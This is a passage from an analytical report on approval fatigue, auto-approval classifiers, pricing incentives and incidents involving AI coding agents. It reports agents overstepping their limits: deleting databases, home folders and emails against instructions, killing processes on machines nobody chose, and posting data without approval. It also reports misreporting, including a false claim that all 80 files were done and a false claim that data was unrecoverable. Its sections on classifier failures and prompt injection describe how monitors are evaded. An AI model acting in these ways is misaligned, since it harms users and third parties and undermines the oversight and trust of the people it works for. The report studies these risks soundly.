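| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |
| Yan, a model filtered the requests | 44 people without a software background | 7 of 10 requests | 53.9% |

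These results show that people can review an agent's actions, at least to some extent. But both experiments made reviewing easier than it is in a coding session. Bad requests were common, so participants who had just rejected one had reason to expect another. The sessions were short, and Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Add $12 travel insurance" instead of commands. Anthropic's study had a single bad command among many good ones, which is closer to ordinary use in that respect.

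The studies also differ in what counts as a mistake. Most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as overreach, but some may have thought the call was a good idea. In Anthropic's study, approving the command was much harder to defend.

Yan's comparison between the two groups gives little support to the hope that fewer prompts would bring back careful reading. One group saw 10 requests instead of 18 because a model had filtered out eight harmless actions. Its members still blocked no more of the overreach than the group that saw all 18, though the session may have been too short for fatigue to build up in either group. People's own impressions were also a poor guide to how well they were doing. A third group, which wrote rules in advance, blocked less overreach than the others but felt about as much in control.

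### Harm in real sessions

An experiment with planted commands can't show how much harm manual approval prevents in practice, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

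These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual or auto mode sessions it flagged. If its systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, giving auto mode the higher rate. The flagging rates could equally have been the same, or have differed in the other direction.

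Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the people who tried it early may have been more skilled than those who stuck with manual approval, or may have avoided using it on their riskiest projects. On the other hand, auto mode sessions probably ran longer and gave the agent more opportunities to do damage, which would make a lower rate of harm per session stronger evidence for auto mode. Overall, the result supports auto mode, but much less strongly than the experiment does.

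A claim about productivity has the same problem. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). But developers who delegate a lot of work have the most to gain from auto mode and would produce more pull requests anyway. To show that auto mode caused the increase, Anthropic would need to switch it on for a random half of a company's developers, or at least compare the same developers before and after they adopted it.

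### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI reached a similar design from a different starting point, since Codex already asked for approval only when an action would leave its sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI began offering Auto-review, a mode in which a second agent decides on those requests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

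In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720.

The snapshot shows how much friction Auto-review removes, but not how much danger it lets through, because nobody knows how many of the 713 approved actions were mistakes. OpenAI's headline usability figure has the same limit. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but if those users weren't reading the requests, this agreement isn't evidence of good judgement. The safety figures come from separate tests on synthetic cases, in which the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager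 actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of attack by planted instructions.

OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer of its requests changes. That is accurate about the settings, but in practice an agent that once had to wait all night for someone to approve a download can now finish the job by morning, so it does more before a person decides anything.

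Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users turn off the sandbox, write rules that allow nearly everything, or approve what they don't understand. They found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They also give a commercial reason, writing that a "personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". Both reasons support reducing prompts, so it's impossible to tell from that change alone which mattered more.

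### Where the classifiers fail

Both companies say their classifiers make mistakes. In March Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped to test auto mode, which missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had collected the cases from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later. So a person had caught some of these mistakes at the prompt, and the sample could not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

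In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could have made the check stricter. The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the same cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower second stage cut those false alarms to about 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A vendor has to decide how to balance misses against false alarms, and its wish for a smooth product can influence that decision even after it has removed the human prompts.

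Results from outside Anthropic vary widely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that left the scope or the target unclear, with the user's own things placed next to things that belonged to others. Auto mode allowed 81% of the agent's unsafe actions. Over a third of all the agent's changes to files or systems were made through ordinary file edits that auto mode doesn't check, but auto mode also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. On requests to tidy up old branches, it allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions, although Anthropic uses a vague request of that kind as an example of what auto mode should block.

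Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limit of what the user had authorised. They also tested the April version, which Anthropic has since strengthened. As part of that work, a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research cut the share of synthetic attacks that got through from 12% to 7%.

| Test | What the classifier had to stop | Share it allowed |
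|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping in Codex | about 10% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks | 7% |

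The classifiers do best when a command is plainly dangerous and worst when the danger depends on what the user meant or who owns the files. People also find these ambiguous cases hard, but users at least know what they meant. Human prompts would be most likely to outperform classifiers when the person who made an ambiguous request is the one answering the prompt, but none of the independent tests gave Ji's ambiguous requests to both a classifier and the person who made them.

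Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal the danger to anyone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested approval systems on 682 tasks in which a careless agent would do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with an agent that had no approval system. When Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside a program run by a harmless-looking command, those rates rose to 62.7% and 71.6%. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and ran the unguarded agent in different software, so the results apply to auto mode's general design, not the product Anthropic ships. The results still suggest that replacing a person with a model doesn't solve the problem of uninformative commands.

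In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode. With the checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded against its latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks unaided, so the classifier had few left to stop, and the result supports the better-models explanation more than the case for automated approval. Auto-review made a bigger difference in Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

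The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Instead, less than two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says gets past auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). Willison prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do damage.

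Neither vendor disputes the need for other protection. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI says that its reviewer only checks requests to leave the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

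### How much of the rise this explains

Approval fatigue explains well why approval prompts for everyday commands are disappearing. Users were already avoiding the prompts in large numbers while manual approval was the default, so vendors didn't have to persuade them to give it up. Auto mode adds protection for someone who had bypassed every check, and it probably reduces harm even for someone who clicked through like the testers. In both cases the agent does more before a person decides, but it would be odd to call this added autonomy excessive when the person's decisions had been stopping so little.

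The case for removing prompts applies less to people who did read them. They can switch back to manual approval, and those who know the product well will do so, but newcomers may never learn that they had a choice or that Anthropic advises reviewing important changes by hand.

Fatigue also doesn't explain all of auto mode's other changes. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A user can approve the fortieth request to run a test by reflex, but has to think about a question like "Do you mean the local branches or the ones on the server?" The answer would also supply the information about the user's intentions that the classifier tends to get wrong. Fewer questions make unattended work smoother, which fits the commercial argument better than the fatigue one.

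The case for removing plan review is less clear. Anthropic has kept plan mode, which is consistent with removing only checks that catch little. But it's optional, as in Google's Antigravity, and a new session normally starts work without a plan. That is reasonable for fixing a typo but harder to justify for a large task, given how often people send plans back. The manual prompt for a shell command also now offers the choice "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which encourages people who still review each action to stop.

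If the fatigue explanation is right, harm also shouldn't rise once the prompts are gone. Anthropic's figures on harm predate the change of default, so they cover people who had chosen auto mode, not the much larger group that received it automatically. The company could settle much of this by publishing the rate of serious, unrequested harm in a random sample of all sessions before and after 14 August, including harm to people outside the session.

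## Pricing and competition

The fourth premise of the commercial argument is that vendors earn more, or lose fewer customers, when agents run unattended. An agent that works for hours without asking may attract more customers than one that keeps stopping, but it can also cost its vendor far more to run, so whether the vendor earns more depends on what it charges for.

### Three ways to charge for an agent

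With a flat subscription, customers pay the same each month however much they use the agent. Every token costs the vendor money, so the vendor profits most from subscribers who use the agent lightly. With metering, customers pay for the tokens the agent processes, so the vendor earns more from longer runs. With outcome pricing, customers pay for each completed task, such as a resolved complaint, so the vendor wants to complete many tasks with little computing.

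Suppose a vendor has two users. One asks the agent a few questions a day and costs $5 a month to serve, while the other leaves agents running overnight and costs $60. The table compares a hypothetical $20 flat plan with metered prices set for a 25% margin, meaning a quarter of the price is profit.

| User | Cost to serve | Profit on a $20 flat plan | Metered price | Profit when metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
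| Light | $5 | $15 | $6.67 | $1.67 |
| Heavy | $60 | −$40 | $80 | $20 |

On the flat plan, the loss on one heavy user cancels the profit from nearly three light ones. The vendor might still advertise unattended work to attract subscribers, but it has good reason to ration it with usage limits or a cheaper model. Under metered pricing, the heavy user is worth twelve times as much as the light one if they keep working as before, but many wouldn't when their bill rises from $20 to $80.

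### Copilot's move to metering

GitHub Copilot used to meter usage by request rather than by token. Subscribers got a monthly allowance of "premium requests", 300 on the $10 plan, and could buy more at four cents each. According to GitHub's guide to the old system, only the prompts a user sent counted as requests, so anything the agent did on its own to complete the task was free. In July 2025 GitHub (2025) set the price of a coding-agent session at one request, however complex the task, and told customers they could delegate up to 20 times more tasks within their allowance. Under the later rules, each comment a user made to steer the agent during a session cost another request.

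At the standard rate, a subscriber could start 300 sessions a month and leave them alone, or start 75 and correct each one three times. The four-cent charge for a correction probably didn't stop anyone from fixing a serious mistake, but users paid each time they stepped in and paid little beyond server time to let the agent continue.

GitHub had the opposite incentive, because it bore most of the cost of long sessions. According to LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), internal documentation suggested that the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled between January and April 2026. GitHub (2026) then announced that all Copilot plans would move to usage-based billing on 1 June. It said that "a quick chat question and a multi-hour autonomous coding session" could cost the user the same, and that it could no longer absorb the difference.

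The monthly prices stayed the same, but the $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which the agent uses up at each model's published token rates. Autocomplete suggestions don't use credits. Employers can set budgets for the whole company, a department or a single user, and decide whether work stops when the credits run out. Annual subscribers could keep the old system until their plans expired.

The change ended the surcharge on steering and made long unattended sessions expensive for the customers who start them, so customers now have more reason to limit how long an agent runs. It also gave GitHub less reason to restrict heavy users, which GitHub listed among the benefits.

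Other vendors made similar changes. LeadDev reports that OpenAI moved Codex from flat subscriptions to token-based prices in its business plans, and that Cursor and Windsurf replaced simple request limits with credits or quotas. In a thread on its forum, *What is the pricing structure for using Cloud Agents?*, Cursor replied that it bills cloud agents at the model's token rate and charges nothing extra for the virtual machine. Anthropic still sells subscriptions with usage limits alongside metered access, so it profits from some customers' long runs and loses money on others'.

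### What customers pay for in a long run

A long run isn't necessarily unsupervised, so it matters what the agent does with the tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with experts' difficulty ratings. Each model attempted each task four times without human help, for a total of 16,000 runs.

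The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. Most of these were input tokens, because the agent software resends the whole history to the model at every step. A file the agent opens early therefore adds to the cost of every later step, although at a discounted rate.

Spending more on an attempt often didn't improve accuracy. Across four attempts at each task, ranked by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and could cost up to thirty times as much. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, probably because they couldn't detect when to stop. Most of these models are now old, but customers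 who pay by the token still pay for failed runs.

Bai and colleagues also divided the runs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into phases. Planning and other preparation took 10% of the steps, testing 17%, and final checks and tidying up another 10%. A metered vendor earns money from this work just as it does from edits. If a person reviews the agent's plan and sends it back, the vendor also gets paid for the revision. Metering alone therefore doesn't favour direct action over review.

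Per-token pricing gives vendors a reason to shorten waits for approval. If an agent stops at midnight to ask for approval and nobody answers until eight, the vendor sells no tokens during those hours. It loses that revenue for good only if the customer would have given the agent more work in that time. Otherwise, it earns the revenue later.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of eight cents per hour of running time, on top of tokens, for agents that Anthropic hosts. Time spent waiting for a person to confirm an action doesn't count. But a long pause can still raise the bill, because models reuse recently processed text from a temporary cache at a much lower price. For customers who pay by the token, Claude Code keeps this cache for five minutes by default. If a reviewer takes six minutes to check a delete command in a session with 200,000 tokens of history, the next step with Claude Opus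 5.5 costs about $1.00 instead of $0.04.

High costs can also give developers a reason to review an agent's plan before it starts work. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large companies at $150 to $250 per developer per month, and recommends plan mode for complex tasks because it prevents "expensive re-work when the initial direction is wrong". *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that specifying a task carefully can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. A vendor might recommend plan review, even if it sells fewer tokens in the short term, because it wants to keep its customers.

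Metering could even add a new approval step, based on cost. Bai and colleagues suggest that vendors warn users about expensive runs and ask permission before starting them. The models they tested usually underestimated their own token use, and their predictions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at most). Such a warning could therefore flag unusually expensive jobs but not give a reliable estimate of the price.

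### Paying for completed tasks

Outcome pricing could do more to discourage human involvement, because a vendor may earn nothing when a person finishes the job. The software company Intercom, for example, used to charge for its customer-service agent, Fin, only when Fin resolved a conversation with no person involved.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 disputes over charges each month. Fin collects the facts, and an employee approves each refund. Under the old rule, Intercom would have earned nothing from these conversations. If the shop had let Fin issue the refunds itself, Intercom would have earned $990 at its current price of $0.99 each, so it had a direct financial reason to want the employee's approval step removed.

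Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced in March that the company would also charge when Fin does its part and then hands over to a person as planned. Intercom said customers' policies and need for oversight often required a person to confirm the action. It now earns the same $990 whether or not the employee approves the refunds. Here the pricing changed to accommodate customers' demand for review, rather than pushing them to give it up.

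The billing rules still treat some kinds of human involvement differently, according to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

| What happens in the conversation | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| Fin answers, and the customer leaves without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin completes a procedure that ends with a planned handoff to a person | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| Fin hands over under the business's general escalation rules | No |
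| Fin asks a clarifying question, and the customer never replies | No |

If Fin is unsure what a customer wants, it can guess or ask. If the customer then gives up and leaves, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guessed but nothing if it asked. Intercom reduces this incentive to guess by cancelling the charge if the customer returns to the conversation for more help, and by having Fin hand over the conversation for free when it detects frustration. There's no sign that Intercom has trained Fin to guess, but an agent tuned purely for revenue under these rules would probably ask too few questions.

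Sierra, which also sells customer-service agents, says that outcome pricing works only for highly autonomous software whose results customers can clearly attribute to it. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) adds that the vendor can still decide "whether there's a person in the loop". But Sierra doesn't charge for most cases that the agent has to escalate, so it too usually earns more when the agent handles a case alone.

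### Two vendors and the approval step

Vendors may lose customers by interrupting them, whatever the vendors charge for. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two vendors, A and B, sell similar agents and can each keep or drop their approval steps. If both keep them, each earns 10. A vendor that drops them while its rival keeps them wins customers worth 4 from the rival, because its agent finishes sooner. Dropping them also costs a vendor 2 in refunds and lost reputation, because its agent makes more mistakes.

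| | B keeps approvals | B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approvals** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **A drops approvals** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B keeps its approvals, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops them, A earns 8 by doing the same and 6 by keeping them. B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping its approvals, but both then earn 8 instead of the 10 they would earn if both kept them.

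More generally, if dropping approvals wins a vendor customers worth *g* and extra mistakes cost it *c*, its profit rises by *g* − *c* whatever its rival does. Both vendors therefore drop approvals if *g* is greater than *c*. They keep them if few customers would switch for a faster agent, or if mistakes cost the vendor enough. Because *c* excludes losses to third parties unless the vendor has to pay for them, both vendors could drop approvals that prevent far more harm than they cost.

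However, the game doesn't show that dropping approvals is a mistake. If the approvals caught almost nothing, *c* would be close to zero, both vendors would still earn about 10, and their customers would save time. Anthropic and OpenAI began offering replacements for approval prompts within about a month of each other. The game predicts this, but one would also expect it if both had noticed that nobody was reading the prompts. The table doesn't include the replacement they chose, automated approval, which keeps most of the speed that attracts customers and prevents some of the mistakes.

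### OpenClaw and its rivals

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents with few built-in safeguards, quickly became popular in early 2026. Its rise tested this kind of competition, because if customers simply preferred the agent with the fewest restrictions, rivals should have removed theirs.

Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* describes several companies' agent products. Nvidia's chief executive said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy, and Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. Perplexity presented its own agent as a safer alternative. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people use their phones to start tasks for an agent on their computer. One entrepreneur called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups". Snowflake, a data company, launched an agent for office tasks.

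These vendors evidently thought that businesses would pay for safeguards, so the assumption that restrictions lose customers doesn't hold for every buyer. Prices for coding tools suggest the same. According to Stripe's *Pricing models for AI coding companies*, vendors typically reserve audit logs and controls over what a tool can access for their more expensive enterprise plans. Vendors can therefore make money from these safeguards, though customers on cheaper plans may not get them.

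But a more secure agent doesn't necessarily ask for more approvals. A vendor can restrict which files an agent may reach and still let it use them without approval. Dispatch makes close supervision harder, since the user may be on a train while the agent works at home. All these companies followed OpenClaw towards agents that do more by themselves, and competed over how to limit the damage. This supports the premise that demand pulls vendors towards autonomy, but not the stronger claim that they compete by removing every safeguard. It also suggests that the pull doesn't come only from vendors' prices, because people chose OpenClaw even though no company was selling them tokens or subscriptions for it.

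### Agents that stop too soon

Vendors also risk losing customers when their agents do too little. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix any problems. The agent reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. In April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had become "lazy" and often chose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

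Developers' efforts to save money may contribute to such problems. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade models' answers during training tend to prefer long ones. Long answers cost more, so developers also train models to be brief, and if they overdo it, the models do less than users asked. Flat subscriptions add to the incentive to shorten answers, because the vendor keeps whatever it saves on tokens.

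An agent that does too little work is a different problem from one that asks too many questions. If the agent had opened 11 files, said so and asked whether to continue, the user would have known how much had been done. Instead, the user received a full report on work the agent hadn't done. But in both cases the agent stops before the job is finished, so training an agent not to stop early could easily make it less willing to ask questions too. Complaints about unfinished work may therefore lead vendors to give agents more autonomy, even when the real problem was a false report.

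Customers also complain about the opposite fault. In July, Nolan also reported that several developers had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.6 delete their files without being told to, and that OpenAI said it was working on a fix. Vendors heard about both faults because their own customers were the ones harmed.

### When skipping the check pays

Companies that use agents also have to decide how much checking to pay for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it can be rational for a company to deploy agents whose work nobody verifies. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it, *V*, depends on people:

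*V* = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the wage of the expert who checks the work, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. A company automates the task if an agent costs less than a worker. It verifies the result only if *V* is below *B*, the most it will pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies use agents for these tasks without checking the results, because checking would cost more than they expect to lose.

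Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $2,000 of harm, or $20 on average, of which the company would bear $5 and outsiders $15. A check that would catch every error costs $10. The company saves $5 on average by skipping the check, although running it would leave the company and outsiders $10 better off in total. If the check cost $30, skipping it would be right even with the outsiders' losses included, so unverified work is not always a sign of excess autonomy.

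The model's measure of the danger leaves out this comparison. It multiplies the amount of work agents do by the share that people can't affordably verify and by how far the agents have drifted from what people want. If agents do 100 units of work, 40% of it unverified, and the drift is 0.1, the result is 4. If the work doubles and the unverified share rises to 60%, with the same drift, the result is 12. These numbers are made up too, since the paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate them from data.

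Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can check to widen, because human time is limited and automating junior jobs removes the practice that makes people experts. They also assume that AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check, so using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. The tests of Claude Code's classifier only partly support this assumption. The classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did, but it let through most of the unsafe actions that followed ambiguous requests.

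Three developments could narrow the gap, according to the paper. Better monitoring tools could condense an agent's behaviour into a form an expert can check quickly. Simulated practice could train new experts when junior jobs disappear. Developers could also design agents to act cautiously when nobody can check them. The paper adds that liability and insurance can raise *B*, the amount a company will spend on checking. In the invented example, the company would start paying for the $10 check once it had to bear more than half of the expected $20 of harm.

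## Mistakes and who pays for them

The fifth premise of the commercial argument is that the people who decide how much an agent may do bear too little of the harm from mistakes. An accident alone doesn't prove this, because every check takes time and some prevent too little harm to justify that time.

### When a review is worth doing

Reviewing an action pays when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* is the cost of the review.

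Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful action costs $2,000. The reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Each review takes ten seconds, which costs $0.20 if the developer costs $72 an hour. On average, a review prevents about $0.27 of harm (0.001 × $2,000 × 0.136), so it is worth doing.

If the person who chooses the setting bears only half of any loss, the review is worth about $0.14 to them but costs $0.20. They will skip it, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost, and the agent ends up with too much autonomy. If the reviewer catches only 5% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts, the review prevents $0.10 of harm, so dropping it is justified even for someone who bears the whole loss. The agent still causes an average of $2 of harm per action, though, so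 a better check might be well worth its cost.

With these numbers, review is worthwhile overall if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful actions. For the person deciding whether to use review, it may be worthwhile only if the reviewer catches a much larger share.

| Share of the loss the decision-maker bears | Catch rate at which review starts to pay for them |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 20% |
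| A quarter | 40% |
| A tenth | 100% |

Someone who bears half the loss therefore makes the wrong choice only if the catch rate is between 10% and 20%, while someone who bears a tenth of it gains nothing even from a perfect reviewer. Underestimating the risk can have the same effect as bearing only part of the loss. A user who bears the whole loss but thinks harmful actions are half as common as they are will also value the review at $0.14.

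The rule also shows when a person should check actions that a classifier has already checked. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. If a dangerous command causes a $2,000 loss, adding the testers would prevent about one cent of harm per action. The loss would have to exceed roughly $35,000 to justify the ten seconds they spend on each action. This supports removing everyday prompts while keeping human review for changes to important live systems.

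Because the rule uses averages, it understates the value of review to a small company that one bad deletion could bankrupt.

### Losses that fell on the user

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, after Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the data. The heise article *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and the live product.

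The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. The app was only a demo, but heise puts his loss at around 100 hours of work.

Within days, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases reduces the potential loss without adding approval prompts, while the planning mode lets users review what the agent proposes before it acts. Replit had good reason to act quickly, because Lemkin had complained where many potential customers could read about it.

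A year later, several users lost files to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had warned of something similar in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), which reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user allowed it to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model's coding, particularly on long runs.

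The system card also describes a small tradeoff between caution and autonomy. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to keep them from overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without those instructions "while improving autonomy". The flagship version, Sol, then scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. No evidence links this change to the deletions that followed.

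eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three of them. The developer Joey Kudish said the agent finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home folder. He had backups. The investor Matt Shumer lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said the agent had emptied the tables of a live database by running destructive tests on it.

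Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, investigated a handful of reports. He said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the deletions most commonly occurred in full access mode, with the sandbox and automatic review both off. The agent would try to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, then delete the real folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". His account explains the lost home folders better than it explains Lemos's database.

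OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It promised more safeguards and updated its documentation to steer developers towards safer modes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists stricter automated checks on risky deletions and further safety training among the later fixes.

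Users had to choose full access, which Trębacz and colleagues had described in April as a mode that "removes friction at the expense of oversight". Kudish and Shumer also bore their own losses, which suggests that they underestimated how often the agent would make such a mistake, or how much it could destroy, rather than that they were careless with other people's property. Backups made a large difference to how much was lost. Among the reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that mention whether the user could recover the files, 23% describe a total loss and another 17% a partial one.

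Users may also believe they have more control than they do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which a safety director at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval before deleting emails. She said the agent lost the instruction when it summarised its conversation history to save space, and then deleted the emails.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. A strict control that the user had understood correctly failed in only three. Sixteen people noticed the problem only after the damage. Such users can't apply the break-even rule sensibly, because they think they already have a check that isn't there.

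### Losses that fell on other people

A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is harder to interpret because the accounts conflict. In February, the Financial Times cited anonymous employees in reporting that Amazon's own coding agents had caused at least two outages. One employee said that an agent called Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to TechTarget. The resulting outage reportedly lasted 13 hours.

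Amazon replied that the claim of a second outage was "entirely false". It said the one outage affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

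In both accounts, the agent had broader permissions than it should have had. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon treats this as user error and not a problem of AI autonomy. But an overly broad role gives an agent too much autonomy, whoever configured the role. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. To judge how much the agent contributed, we would need to know how often a person would have chosen to delete it, and neither account includes that information.

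The failure was in how Amazon deployed Kiro, its own product; Kiro's default doesn't appear to have been at fault. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the coding tool. That goal gave engineers a reason to use the agent but no comparable reason to narrow its permissions, though it didn't require unreviewed use. Any customers the outage inconvenienced had no say in the goal or the permissions.

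In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval, according to The Information, which saw an incident report. The episode exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled".

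ComplexDiscovery writes that the agent was supposed to send its answer privately, and that data was exposed for two hours. It attributes the exposure to the content of the post. It isn't clear how technical advice could expose data, though someone may have followed the advice. Meta hasn't published a detailed account, so outsiders can't tell what it changed afterwards.

This is a good case for proposal and review. If the agent had written a draft, the engineer could have read it and decided whether to post it in perhaps a minute. The review would mostly have benefited Meta and the people whose data was exposed. None of those people had chosen the agent, and they may never learn whether their data was involved.

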